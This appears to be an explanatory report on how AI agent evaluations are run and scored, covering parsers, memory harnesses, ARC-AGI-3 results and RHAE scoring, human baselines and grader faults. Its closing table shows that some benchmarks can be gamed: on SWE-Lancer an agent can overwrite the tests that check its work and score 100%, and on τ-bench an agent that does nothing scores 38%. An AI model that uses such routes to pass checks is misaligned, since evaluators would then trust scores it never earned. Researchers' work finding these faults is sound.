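Invalid actions were a major cause of failure in 2023. *AgentBench* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) tested 27 models in eight environments and recorded why each episode ended. In the database task, 53.3% of episodes ended because the model broke the format rules, under a strict check that allowed no retry. In the household task, 64.1% ended with an illegal action, although the simulator listed the model's options at every turn. In a card game, 38.5% ended with a format error and 10.2% with an illegal action.

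These figures count episodes, which makes the problem look larger than a count of replies would. Liu and colleagues estimate that a database task takes about five turns. If every reply were equally likely to fail, a 14% error rate per reply would be enough to end 53% of five-turn episodes.

The best recent models almost never propose invalid actions. Ouyang and colleagues measured invalid actions as a share of all proposed actions for 18 combinations of model and control set. The rate was below 0.1% in 15 of them, including those with GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The exceptions were GLM-4.6V at 8.3%, Qwen3-VL-30B at 2.7% and UI-TARS-1.5-7B at 0.4%. Qwen3-VL-30B's 2.7% was for named game actions. Its rate with keyboard and mouse controls was below 0.1%, so a model's error rate in one format is a poor predictor of its rate in another.

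Even a small rate of invalid actions matters in long episodes. *GameWorld* allows 100 actions per task. If the harness ended an episode at the first invalid action and errors were independent, Qwen3-VL-30B would complete all 100 actions in about 6% of episodes, and GLM-4.6V in almost none.

High rates of parsing failure still occur. In *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026), 192 of 500 attempts at WebShop, the simulated online shop, ended because the parser could not read the reply. The study left these attempts out of its main analysis but warned against treating them as neutral missing data, because a model is probably more likely to produce a malformed reply when the task is going badly. Scoring only the other 308 attempts without reporting the exclusion would therefore probably overstate the agent's performance.

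Most current agents fail mainly for reasons other than format. *DynamicMCPBench* (2026) classified the failures in 54,000 runs by 24 models that used live software tools. In 49% of the failures, the agent had not gathered everything the task required, and in 32% it never reached a tool it needed. In another 18%, the agent made up the value of an argument, although the call itself may have been readable.

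### Reading the same replies with another parser

Evaluators can measure how much a parser affects scores by saving the replies and scoring them again with a different parser. Sun, Shi and He (2026) did this in *TRACE* with agents that searched a database for the cause of a change in a simulated advertising campaign. One parser required the complete answer format, including a list of evidence, while the other required only the fields that determine whether the answer is right.

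| Model | Complete format required | Only the decision required |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 14.0% | 15.9% |
| The same, trained by reward alone | 31.7% | 43.4% |
| The same, trained on worked examples | 63.7% | 63.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 68.6% |

The stricter parser would have missed more than a quarter of the second model's correct answers while leaving the third model's score unchanged. The effect differs so much between models that adding a fixed correction to every score would not remove it.

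Even the more lenient parser could not read many answers. It extracted a decision from 53% of attempts by the untrained Qwen3.5-35B and 88% of attempts by the larger Qwen3.5-122B. The larger model got 28.3% of all attempts correct and the smaller one 15.9%, but among readable attempts the rates were close, at about 32% and 30%. Much of the larger model's apparent advantage may therefore come from giving a readable answer more often, although the smaller model may also have failed to give one mainly on the harder tasks.

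*Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* (2026) compared a parser that accepted only lines beginning "DECISION:" with one that also accepted labels such as "VERDICT:". Both parsers failed on 2.2% of replies from 12 frontier models. For one specially trained model, the strict parser failed on 13.2% of replies and the more lenient one on 0.5%, because training had taught the model to use a different label. A developer who looked only at the strict result would have rejected a working model.

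A lenient parser doesn't always raise scores. In *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification* (2026), a question-set study, relaxing the parser cut unreadable replies from 58.3% to 1.9%. Accuracy rose on some groups of claims but fell on one, from 79.1% to 71.5%. It could not have fallen if the strict score had counted every rejected reply as wrong. The strict score presumably excluded those replies, which in that group were wrong more often than the rest.

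In a simulator, rescoring saved replies with a new parser can recover a final answer, but not the turns that would have followed if the harness had parsed an earlier reply correctly. Jin and colleagues' results are consistent with this. On questions about a passage, better harnesses seemed to add up to 44 points, but only 2 points remained when the researchers checked whether each reply contained a correct answer. On a task where the agent had to carry out a procedure, the gain fell only from 48 points to 46. Most of that gain came from letting the agent retry failed steps, and no parser can add a step that the agent never completed. To measure the harness's effect on such tasks, the evaluator has to run the episodes again.

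### Is following the format part of the skill?

There is a good argument for counting invalid actions against the model. An agent that works with other software has to send commands the software can parse, and users will notice that it is unreliable if it stops following the rules after 40 turns. Ouyang and colleagues treat the rate of invalid actions as a direct sign of how well a model follows instructions.

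The evaluator usually invents the reply format, and a company that used the agent would write a parser to suit its model. The format may also be easy to teach. In Sun and colleagues' study, training on 1,200 worked examples raised the share of readable answers from 53% to 100%. A formatting failure that a little training can remove is weak evidence about whether the model can diagnose an advertising campaign.

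Choosing a legal action is more plausibly part of the skill being tested than formatting it correctly. In *GroundAct* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025), agents succeeded on 85–96% of tasks when the instruction fully specified the action, but on only 29–53% when they had to work out from the state whether the action was possible. An agent has to understand the scene to know that a box is too heavy to lift alone, but not to put the word "lift" between the right brackets. A harness can therefore repair brackets to make the test fairer, but if it replaces illegal moves with legal ones, it does part of the task for the agent.

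In most tests of ability, the evaluator should accept any reply whose meaning is clear, allow a retry or two for format errors, and let illegal moves have their normal consequences. If the agent will have to work with software that rejects malformed commands and can't ask again, the test should also reject them without a retry. For a dangerous task, the parser should be as forgiving as possible, because a low score caused by a missing bracket could make a capable model look safe.

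## Deciding what the agent may remember and use

A language model keeps nothing from one call to the next, so an agent can use earlier events only if the harness puts them back into the prompt or stores them where the model can look them up. The harness can also supply tools, such as a place to run code, and advice about the task. On the 25 public games of *ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% with a plain harness, 38.3% when it could keep its reasoning, and about 95% with a much more elaborate harness.

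### What a harness can add

Most leading models reason privately before they reply. If the harness discards this reasoning after each turn, the next prompt contains the agent's last action but not the plan behind it. The harness can instead send the reasoning back with the next request, though it often cannot read the text because the provider keeps it hidden.

Visible notes serve a similar purpose. The system prompt printed in *ARC-AGI-3* states that the model's entire reply will carry over to the next turn, so the model can keep information by writing it there. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra invented a shorthand for its notes in each game. In one game, it listed the screen coordinates of the controls that rotated a mechanism or changed its length. In another, it recorded the turn number, its position, the direction it faced and whether it was carrying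 anything.

An agent that can run code can search its past instead of rereading it. A harness from Duke University lets the model run Python on the record of earlier frames and actions, so the prompt needs to hold only what the model retrieves. Agents also use code to plan. When Astra could run programs, it wrote a route finder for a maze-like game, then added programs for combat and for moving patrols, and one that checked its predictions against what happened.

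Some harnesses divide the work among several calls to a model. In Symbolica AI's Arcgentica, an orchestrator assigns all play to sub-agents, which return short written summaries. This keeps the bulky frames out of the orchestrator's prompt. NVIDIA's AVO system (2026) has one main agent and a supervisor that watches for repeated, unproductive cycles and can suggest another approach. In Karten's *Continual Harness*, the agent stores memories, writes reusable skills and revises its own prompt as it plays.

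Finally, the harness can contain advice, from a general tip such as "test one control at a time" to a manual for the test game. *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set* (Bedi, 2026) reports that Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 96.42% on the public games after learning from manuals written by GPT-5.6. This result is useful evidence that one model can teach another, but it is a poor measure of whether Gemini 3.7 Flash can work out an unfamiliar game, because GPT-5.6 had already done much of that work.

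### Dropping old turns or summarizing them

Every model has a limit on how much text it can process at once, and a long game will exceed it. The simplest remedy is rolling truncation, in which the harness deletes the oldest messages until the rest fit. With compaction, a model writes a summary of the conversation so far, which replaces the old messages.

ARC Prize's official harness truncated the conversation at 175,000 characters. A frame of 64 × 64 cells takes at least 4,096 characters, so the conversation could hold at most 42 frames, and one action can return several frames. Even a very efficient agent needs far more than 42 actions per game. NVIDIA's agent used 6,624 actions to finish the 25 public games, or about 265 per game.

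Suppose an agent discovers on turn 3 that clicking a certain square opens a door, and meets the next door on turn 60. Under truncation, the message recording the discovery is gone by then, so the agent will know about the square only if it copied the fact into its later notes. Under compaction, the summary can state the rule in one line, and the agent can use it for the rest of the game.

Compaction can also lose the discovery if the summary leaves out the square. If the summary gives the wrong square, the agent may rely on it for hundreds of turns. Truncation at least keeps the recent turns exactly as they happened.

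The two methods also differ in prompt length. Once a truncated conversation reaches its limit, the model rereads about 175,000 characters at every turn. A compacted conversation shrinks each time it is summarized and then grows again, so its prompt averages about 90,000 characters if each summary takes 5,000. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) adds that a nearly full context window can slightly impair a model's performance.

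Truncation can still work if the agent keeps what it needs elsewhere. The Duck, the Tufa Labs entry that led the *ARC-AGI-3* competition in June 2026, continually drops its oldest messages. It converts the game into Python variables and works on them in a live session, so some of its knowledge can survive outside the conversation.

Whether more history helps depends on its format. In the maze sweep by Guruprasad and colleagues, models solved fewer mazes when the harness sent the history as a chat.

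### The *ARC-AGI-3* scores, March to December 2026

ARC Prize's official scores come from the semi-private games, but outside developers can test only on the public ones, and scores on the two sets can't be compared. The technical report describes the public games as easier than the semi-private ones, but ARC Prize's current testing policy describes them as harder. On either set, a score near 100% means that the agent completed nearly every level with about as few actions as the people ARC Prize tested.

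When the benchmark launched in March 2026, frontier models scored below 1% on the semi-private games: 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.6, 0.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 0.2% for GPT-5.4 and 0.1% for Grok 4.20. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% and Claude Opus 5 about 30%.

The result puzzled OpenAI because its model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had finished Pokémon FireRed and solved open problems in mathematics. OpenAI's researchers read the trajectories and saw that the model spent a long time on every action but made little progress. They attributed much of this to the harness, which discarded the model's private reasoning after each action. GPT-5.6 Sol therefore had to work out the game again from a list of moves and brief notes, and truncation removed the older moves as the game went on.

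OpenAI reran the public games with retained reasoning and compaction, two settings it uses in its own products. The score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much output. OpenAI estimates from the gameplay logs that the average human tester would score 48%. The 38.3% is for both settings together, so it doesn't show how much each contributed.

In September, ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra on the semi-private games with two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every provider and lets the model carry forward only its visible notes. The Provider Adapter uses the provider's own memory features, which for Astra are retained reasoning and compaction. ARC Prize ran each harness at six levels of reasoning effort.

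| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The headline scores of 62.7% and 99.9% come from different effort levels. The gap between the Standard and Provider Adapter runs is 36 points at maximum effort and about 80 at low effort. The Standard runs also cost 1.5 to 2.5 times as much, at roughly $26,000 to $50,000 each, compared with $17,000 to $23,000 for the Provider Adapter runs. Effort made almost no difference with the Provider Adapter, where scores ranged from 98.0% to 99.9%. ARC Prize bases each score on a single run, so that variation may well be chance.

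Oddly, Astra did better in the Standard column with no reasoning than with a little. This may be because a model with no private reasoning does its thinking in the visible reply, which the harness keeps. At low effort, Astra may have moved some of that thinking into its private reasoning, which the harness discarded. With one run per level, this is only a guess, but it would fit OpenAI's account of what went wrong in July.

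The most recent results come from an ARC Prize announcement of December 4. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model to score 100% with the Provider Adapter, and that it scored 70.3% with the Standard harness. Claude Fable 5.2 had the best Standard score, at 81.2%.

| Model (semi-private games) | Date | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | – |
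| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

The first two rows come from ARC Prize's only official harness at the time. Fable 5.2's 97.7% comes from ARC Prize's running list of results, which gives one score per model and doesn't name the harness. The score must belong in the Provider Adapter column because it is far above the model's Standard score.

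That list appears to mix scores from different harnesses. OpenAI's models rise from 7.78% in July to 99.95% in September, but the July score comes from the plain harness and the September score matches the Provider Adapter's. With the plain harness alone, the rise was from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still very large. The harness may also explain part of the gap between Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5 on that list, since Opus 5's score dates from July.

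### Specialized harnesses

Before launch, ARC Prize hired researchers to build harnesses around three of the public games, then tested the harnesses on the full public set, which the researchers had not seen. The Duke harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, TR87. On another game, BP35, the same model scored 0% with or without the harness. Averaging the two scores with the harness would give about 49% and hide the difference between the games.

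ARC Prize concludes that the model could read the frames and send actions in the required format. This follows at least for TR87, since the harness did not change the model. ARC Prize also concludes that gains from a specialized harness don't carry over to unseen games. The evidence for this is weaker, because TR87 was not one of the three games the researchers had worked from. Unless they had encountered it some other way, the harness transferred to one new game and failed on another. This makes the harness unreliable, but it does not show that harnesses can't generalize.

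By the summer, several teams had reported nearly perfect scores on the public games. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, by Zeng, Wang and colleagues, describes a harness called Schema. The agent first decides which parts of the grid are objects and which of their properties matter. It then writes a program that predicts how each action changes them, compares the predictions with the frames it has recorded, and corrects the program when they differ. Once the program fits the recorded frames, the agent uses it to plan.

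*ARC-AGI-3* counts only inputs to the game, so an agent that has written its own copy of the game can try a thousand plans in the copy without adding to its action count, then play only the best one. The human testers had no such copy and no way to run code. An agent with a copy may therefore use fewer actions than a person partly because its practice isn't counted.

Schema scored 98.98% with Claude models and 95.35% with GPT-5.6 Sol, but both scores include reruns. Zeng and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.8 first, used the newer Claude Fable 5 to rerun any game that scored below 80, and kept the higher score. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the second run used more reasoning effort.

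A rule like this raises the average score even if second runs are no better on average than first runs. Suppose an agent is equally likely to score 60 or 90 on a game, so one run averages 75. If the evaluator reruns every 60 and keeps the better result, the average rises to 82.5. The effect on Schema's total is probably smaller, since most games must have scored well for the total to reach 99%, but 98.98% still isn't the score to expect from one attempt by one model.

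In August, NVIDIA's AVO, which the company had built to write faster code for its chips, completed all 183 public levels with Claude Opus 5 and scored 100%. AVO saves earlier attempts, test results and reasoning in memory, so the agent can resume where it left off. It used about 12% fewer actions than Han and colleagues' harness, which had completed the same levels with the same model in 7,542. But AVO also presents the game as text grids, while the other harness mainly uses pictures, so the saving can't be credited to memory.

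In the subtitle of its post, NVIDIA says the AVO harness raised Claude Opus 5 from a 30% baseline to 100%. The post also warns that the two scores don't measure AVO's contribution, because the reasoning settings and the evaluation differ. The games differ too, since ARC Prize's official 30% score comes from the semi-private games and AVO played only the public ones.

GPT-5.6 Sol allows a fairer comparison, because developers ran it on the same 25 public games with several harnesses.

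| Harness (GPT-5.6 Sol, public games) | Score |
|---|---|
| Official harness | 13.3% |
| Retained reasoning and compaction | 38.3% |
| Schema, with reruns | 95.35% |

Even here, the reruns and differences in effort prevent an exact estimate, but they are unlikely to explain most of an 82-point gap. The harness probably accounts for most of the difference between this model's very low score and its nearly perfect one.

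Adding tools doesn't guarantee such gains. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, whose results are mostly self-reported, lists scores from 5.2% to 100% on the public games. The lowest came from ARC Prize's own run of OpenClaw, a general agent harness, with memory and code execution. DreamTeam, which coordinates six agent roles, scored 38.1% at a cost of $18,000, while a single coding agent called baseline1 scored 99.0% for $400. Many of the best entries build an executable model of the game, as Schema does, but they are also mostly from July, when better models were available, and the leaderboard doesn't separate the two causes.

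Results from the open competition, which uses hidden games, are another reason for caution. According to ARC Prize's account of the June winners, Tufa Labs found that hand-made tools hurt its model, which did better when it improvised its own. The third-placed entry, forge, could generate several candidate actions and score them against each other, but its best run had all the extra components turned off. Its developer also found that results on the public games poorly predicted results on the hidden ones. These entries used small open models, so the same tools might help a stronger one.

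### The case for one plain harness

ARC Prize wants to know how well a model handles tasks nobody prepared it for. If a person studies the games and writes a strategy into the harness, the score partly measures that person. ARC Prize showed this with its own entry on the community leaderboard, the "Human Intelligence Harness", which it describes as having as much human intelligence built in as possible. It scored 95.3% on the public games.

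ARC Prize therefore gave every model the same short prompt and no tools. It described this as testing without a harness, although the code that sends the prompt and trims the history is also a harness. The human testers had also started without instructions, strategies or software. ARC Prize believes a general system should not need a person to design its approach to each new task.

ARC Prize sees some value in work on harnesses and expects the best general ideas from it to move into the models themselves. This has already happened with step-by-step reasoning, which researchers first elicited through prompts and OpenAI later trained into o1. A general model should then benefit from those ideas on every task, and the improvement would show up in tests with the plain harness.

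### The case for the settings people use

OpenAI objects that a plain harness is not neutral. OpenAI trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning in view, and both ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex retain that reasoning. A harness that deletes the reasoning tests the model under conditions that it was not trained for and that its users seldom encounter. Neither of the two settings contains any knowledge of puzzle games, so turning them on does not give the model any human strategy.

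OpenAI had an interest in a better score, and in its post it also recommends the newer of its two programming interfaces to customers. But ARC Prize later ran its own test of Astra on different games and found a gap in the same direction, so the evidence for the effect does not come only from OpenAI.

The comparison with people also supports OpenAI's position. ARC Prize's testers had no notepad, but they could remember why they had pressed a key a minute earlier. A model whose reasoning is discarded after each turn can't, unless it wrote the reason down. ARC Prize can reply that the model was free to write down whatever it liked, and that deciding what to keep is part of the skill. Astra reached 62.7% with notes alone, but scored 36 points higher at the same effort when its reasoning was retained.

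The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports a reply from François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize and designed the benchmark. Chollet ruled out harnesses made for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but accepted general settings that a provider offers to all its customers. The Decoder read this as an admission that the official test had put GPT-5.6 Sol at a disadvantage.

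The distinction is sensible and settles the case of retained reasoning, but other cases are harder. NVIDIA built AVO for programming, which makes it a general system. Yet NVIDIA took parts of AVO's interface with the games from Han and colleagues, who had worked on *ARC-AGI-3* specifically. Someone has to decide how much of that borrowing counts as preparation for the test.

Since September, ARC Prize has reported results from both harnesses and labelled each one. This is the right approach, because the models' order depends on the harness. Claude Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by 11 points with the Standard harness, but trails it by about two with the Provider Adapter, though a gap that small between single runs is weak evidence of a real difference.

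The Standard harness now separates the leading models better than the Provider Adapter does. Scores for Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon span 31 points with the Standard harness, while all three score above 97% with the Provider Adapter. But the Standard harness partly tests how well a model keeps notes when the rest of its reasoning is discarded. A company whose product retains reasoning has little reason to choose a model for that ability.

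Visible notes also let anyone reading the trajectory see what the agent believed. When the provider carries hidden reasoning from turn to turn, the evaluator can't see everything the agent remembered, which makes failures harder to explain. The plain harness doesn't completely remove this problem, because a provider's servers may use their own tools before returning a reply.

### What each score answers, and what to disclose

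Before choosing a harness, an evaluator should decide which of these questions the score has to answer.

| What the agent receives | Question that the score answers |
|---|---|
| The same plain harness as every other model | How do models compare when each must choose what to write down? |
| Its provider's memory settings | How well does the model do under the conditions its provider designed for it? |
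| Code execution, long-term memory or sub-agents | What can the model and this software do together? |
| Advice about the games in the test | Can the model use a solution that someone else has worked out? |

To find out what one addition contributes, an evaluator has to run the same model on the same tasks at the same effort, with and without it. The tasks should be new to whoever built the harness.

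Whatever the harness, an evaluation report should name the model, its effort level and the tasks. It should state what carries over from one turn to the next, how much text the prompt can hold, and what the harness does when the prompt is full. It should list every tool and reproduce any advice given to the agent, stating who wrote the advice and whether they had seen the test tasks. If the evaluator reran any tasks, the report should explain the rules for rerunning them and for choosing which score to report.

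Limits on actions and spending belong there too. ARC Prize stops an agent once it has used five times as many actions as the human baseline for a level. Its testing policy also caps a semi-private run at $10,000, but all 12 Astra runs cost more. A reader who saw only the policy would assume Astra had a much smaller budget than it did.

Schema's developers report a best result of 98.98% on the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3. Claude Opus 4.8 played first, Claude Fable 5 replayed the games that scored below 80, and the higher score counted. A fair description of the result includes these details, because a reader who sees only "99% on ARC-AGI-3" might compare it with an official score from different games.

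## Scoring an episode and finding why it failed

Suppose an agent completes three of a game's five levels and then gets stuck. An evaluator who counts finished games will report 0%, and one who counts levels will report 60%. ARC Prize's rule for *ARC-AGI-3*, which also counts actions, could give about 11%. These scores measure different things, and an evaluator can't tell from any of them why the agent got stuck.

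### Success and progress

The success rate is the share of episodes in which the agent reaches the goal. It is usually what a user cares about, since an expense claim that is 80% complete still hasn't been submitted. But it is not very informative when nearly every episode fails. In the maze study by Guruprasad and colleagues, three models solved 6 of 150 episodes, which is too few to compare the models or to see which mazes they were close to solving.

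Many evaluators therefore add a measure of partial progress. GameWorld, a set of browser games, scores each episode from 0 to 1. According to Han and colleagues, this score is the highest progress the agent reached at any point. The maze study scores the final state, so an agent that gets close to the goal and then moves away loses credit. The first method better measures how far an agent can get, and the second better measures where it would leave a user.

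Progress also needs a scale. A maze is small enough for a program to calculate one exactly. This program, called the oracle, tries every action from the current state, then every action from each resulting state, and continues until it reaches the goal. Because it tries all the shorter routes first, the first solution it finds is the shortest. If *d*(*s*) is the number of actions in the shortest solution from state *s*, progress is

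*p* = 1 − *d*(*s*<sub>T</sub>) / *d*(*s*<sub>0</sub>)

where *s*<sub>0</sub> is the starting state and *s*<sub>T</sub> the state at the end of the episode. A solved maze gives 1. An agent that ends no closer than it began gets 0 or less.

It matters that *d* counts actions, not cells. Suppose a straight corridor has a key at cell 0, the agent at cell 4 facing the goal, a locked door at cell 13 and the goal at cell 14. The agent moves in quarter turns, so turning around takes two actions. The shortest solution is to go back for the key, return, open the door and walk through, which takes 24 actions. We can compare two agents that do only part of this.

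| What the agent does | Cells to the goal | Progress in cells | Actions to the goal | Progress in actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 0% | 24 | 0% |
| Walks straight to the locked door | 2 | 80% | 32 | −33% |
| Goes back and picks up the key | 14 | −40% | 17 | 29% |

Measuring progress in cells makes the agent at the locked door look nearly finished and the one with the key look as if it has gone backwards. The agent with the key is ahead when progress is measured in actions, because the oracle's state includes what the agent is carrying and which doors are open. Guruprasad and colleagues calculated both measures but report progress in actions. The action measure gives credit for picking up the right key without anyone having to write a list of subgoals.

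However, the agent has to discover rules that the oracle already knows. An agent that spends ten actions finding out that a circle on the floor isn't a key has learned something, but its distance to the goal may not have changed. A model can also have a good progress score and a poor success rate. Claude Opus 4.8 solved four mazes, and Kimi K2.6 and Qwen 3.6-27B solved one each, but ranking the models by progress reversed this order. Evaluators should therefore choose their main measure before they see the results.

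For most desktop tasks, no program can calculate the shortest solution, so evaluators have to either list subgoals by hand or score only whether the agent succeeded.

### How *ARC-AGI-3* scores efficiency

*ARC-AGI-3* combines completion with efficiency in a single number called Relative Human Action Efficiency, or RHAE. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* gives the current rule. If people needed *h* actions for a level and the agent needed *a*, the level score is

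*S* = min(1.15, (*h*/*a*)²)

and a level the agent doesn't complete scores 0. The game score is a weighted average in which level 1 has weight 1, level 2 has weight 2, and so on. Suppose the human baseline is 10 actions for each of five levels, and the agent takes 10, 20 and 40 actions on the first three and fails the fourth.

| Level | Agent's actions | Level score | Weight | Score × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
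| 1 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 20 | 0.25 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 40 | 0.0625 | 3 | 0.1875 |
| 4 | fails | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 5 | never reached | 0 | 5 | 0 |

The total is 1.6875 out of 15, or about 11%. The final score of the benchmark is the average over all games.

*ARC-AGI-3* squares the ratio because an agent that needs twice as many actions as a person would otherwise get half the credit. Without the square, the agent in the example would score 18%. Later levels count more because the first is a tutorial that an agent can sometimes pass by luck. The rule compares actions level by level because levels differ in length. In one game, level 6 takes people about 50 actions and level 1 fewer than five, so the agent's performance on level 1 would barely affect a single total for the game.

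An agent can therefore complete a good number of levels and still score low. *OPINE-World* (2026) describes an agent that writes and tests programs to model each game, and reports that the agent completed 160 of the 183 public levels (87%) and scored 78.4%. The OpenClaw harness completed 28 levels (15%) but scored only 5.2%.

The *ARC-AGI-3* paper contradicts itself about the cap of 1.15. Its text gives the highest level score as 115%, but its formula caps the ratio *h*/*a* at 1.15 and then squares it, which would allow 132%. The cap should be applied after squaring. Han and colleagues, who used the official scorer, apply it this way, and both the scoring documentation and the release notes that ARC Prize (2026) publishes with its software give 1.15 as the maximum score for a level.

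The difference can be large. If an agent takes eight actions on each of the first four levels and 20 on the fifth, against a baseline of 10, its game score is 85% under the current rule and 96.5% under the paper's formula.

A second cap limits the game score to the weighted share of levels completed. An agent that finishes four levels out of five can't score more than 10/15, or 67%, however fast it was. *Witness* (2026), a set of puzzle games that borrows the rule, explains that the two caps together let unusual efficiency on one level make up for inefficiency on another, but never for a level the agent didn't solve.

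The rule has also changed since the benchmark launched in March 2026. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026) records that on April 14 the human baseline moved from the second-best player to the median player, and the cap rose from 1 to 1.15. With the same baseline, the agent in the last example would have scored 75% under the old cap. ARC Prize put the overall effect of both changes at only about half a percentage point.

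It also replaced 15 of the 25 public games with new versions on the same day. According to *Workspace Optimization* (2026), the human baselines for those games rose from a total of 9,215 actions to 10,253. Some of that increase may come from the new definition of the baseline rather than from harder games. Because both the games and the baseline definition changed, a score on the public games should be reported with its date.

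RHAE measures efficiency poorly near the top of its scale. An agent reaches the cap with about 7% fewer actions than the baseline, and using even fewer doesn't raise its score. ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra, run at maximum effort with its provider's memory features, used fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Another agent could use twice as many actions as Astra and still get nearly the same score. Han and colleagues report total actions alongside RHAE for this reason.

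AI GameStore, a benchmark of real-time games, scores an agent on each game as a percentage of the human median, with a minimum of 1, and takes the geometric mean across games. An agent that matches the human median in nine games and scores the minimum in the tenth gets 63, whereas an ordinary average would give 90. The geometric mean suits evaluators who want to reward all-round ability, but a single broken game can greatly lower the overall score.

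### What "humans score 100%" means

ARC Prize describes its games as 100% solvable by humans, meaning that at least two of the roughly ten people who tried each game completed all its levels on their first attempt. A typical person may not solve every game.

ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that players completed the whole game in 145 of 342 attempts (42%) across the 25 public games. All ten people who tried the game r11l finished it, compared with two of 14 for bp35 and two of 12 for sp80.

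The two-person rule is also fairly easy to pass by chance. If only one person in ten could solve a game, a panel of ten would include at least two solvers about 26% of the time. Passing it shows that people can solve the game without training, which is what ARC Prize wanted to establish, but it is weak evidence that the game is easy.

For each level, ARC Prize sets the efficiency baseline at the median number of actions among the people who completed it, using the higher of the two middle values when the number of people is even. Only two people completed the last level of sp80, so the one who took more actions sets the baseline for a level that carries 29% of the game's score. The baseline for level 1 of the same game is based on many more people.

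A score of 100% therefore represents an imaginary player who finishes every level about as efficiently as the median person who completed it. OpenAI estimates that the average real tester scores 48% on the public games, which is a better baseline for comparing a model with a typical person. A model that scores 50% on those games does about as well as the average tester.

Even 48% may underestimate what people can do. The testers were members of the public in San Francisco, paid $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session plus $5 for each game they solved. They could spend 20 minutes or more on a game, but half of the unsuccessful attempts lasted less than six minutes. Some of these testers might have solved the game if the reward had been larger or if they had had fewer games left to play. ARC Prize did exclude sessions in which people clicked through the games with little effort.

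ARC Prize changed the baseline partly to reduce the effect of luck on scores. In at least one level, an early choice that the player had no way to judge could rule out the shortest solution. With the second-best player as the standard, a test taker could lose much of the level's score through one unlucky choice.

An evaluator can also compare an agent's play with the best possible play. *ARC-AGI-3* distinguishes between the fewest actions needed by someone who already knows the game and the fewest that anyone needed on a first attempt. The difference is roughly the number of actions it takes to learn the rules. *Witness* reports scores against the shortest solution as well as against people. Comparing with the shortest solution requires no volunteers, but it counts all exploration as wasted actions.

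The maze study has an exact shortest solution for every maze, and the models did very badly compared with perfect play. It has no human baseline, so we don't know how people would have done with the same pictures and no instructions.

### When to stop an episode

A stuck agent can keep acting forever, so every protocol needs a stopping rule. The maze study uses both a step limit that grows with the length of the shortest solution and a stall rule that ends an episode after 30 steps without change.

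The stall rule ended 139 of the 150 episodes, six ended in success, and five reached the step limit. The models mostly failed by doing nothing useful, and a higher step limit would probably have helped few of them. But an agent that has bumped into a wall 30 times might still try something else on its next move. Running a small sample of episodes without the stall rule would show how often that happens. The models also didn't know how many steps they had left, which might have changed how they played.

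In *ARC-AGI-3*, an attempt at a level ends when the agent completes the level or loses. The agent can also restart the level at any time, which lets it recover from a fatal mistake. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) notes that a restart counts as an action and never takes the agent back to an earlier level.

ARC Prize's own limit on actions is five times the human baseline for each level. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper calls the effect on scores negligible, because an agent that needs more actions than that would get less than 4% for the level anyway. This is true of the level itself, but the agent also can't play later levels. If it runs out of actions on level 2 of a five-level game, it can't earn the 12/15 of the score that comes from levels 3 to 5.

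Han and colleagues found that many runs of GPT-5.6 Sol on the public games ended at a limit. When they raised the action limit from five times the baseline to 2,000 actions per game, and the time limit from 12 to 48 hours per game, the score rose from 47.3% to 51.7%. Raising the limits further made little difference. Part of the gain may be chance, but the effect of the limits isn't obviously negligible. An evaluator can check for this effect by counting the episodes that ended at a limit and looking at what the agent was doing at the time.

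### Graders that give the wrong verdict

In a maze, the simulator can check directly whether the agent is on the goal cell. For a customer's request or a piece of software, someone has to write a program to judge the result, and that program can pass a failed attempt or fail a successful one. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, examined ten popular agent benchmarks for two kinds of fault. A task is invalid if an agent can pass it without the ability it is meant to test, or can't pass it despite having that ability. A grader is invalid if its result doesn't match whether the agent completed the task.

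Seven of the ten benchmarks had invalid tasks, seven had invalid grading, and all ten had shortcomings in how they reported results. The effects on scores were often large.

| Benchmark | Fault | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline tasks | some requests are impossible on purpose, and leaving the records unchanged counts as success | an agent that does nothing scores 38% |
| SWE-Lancer, software jobs | the agent can overwrite the files that test its work | an agent can score 100% without doing any of the jobs |
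| KernelBench, code for graphics chips | the tests vary the numbers but not the size or layout of the data | scores are about 31 points too high |
| WebArena, websites | the grader accepts answers padded with irrelevant text, and some empty ones | scores are 1.4 to 5.2 points too high |
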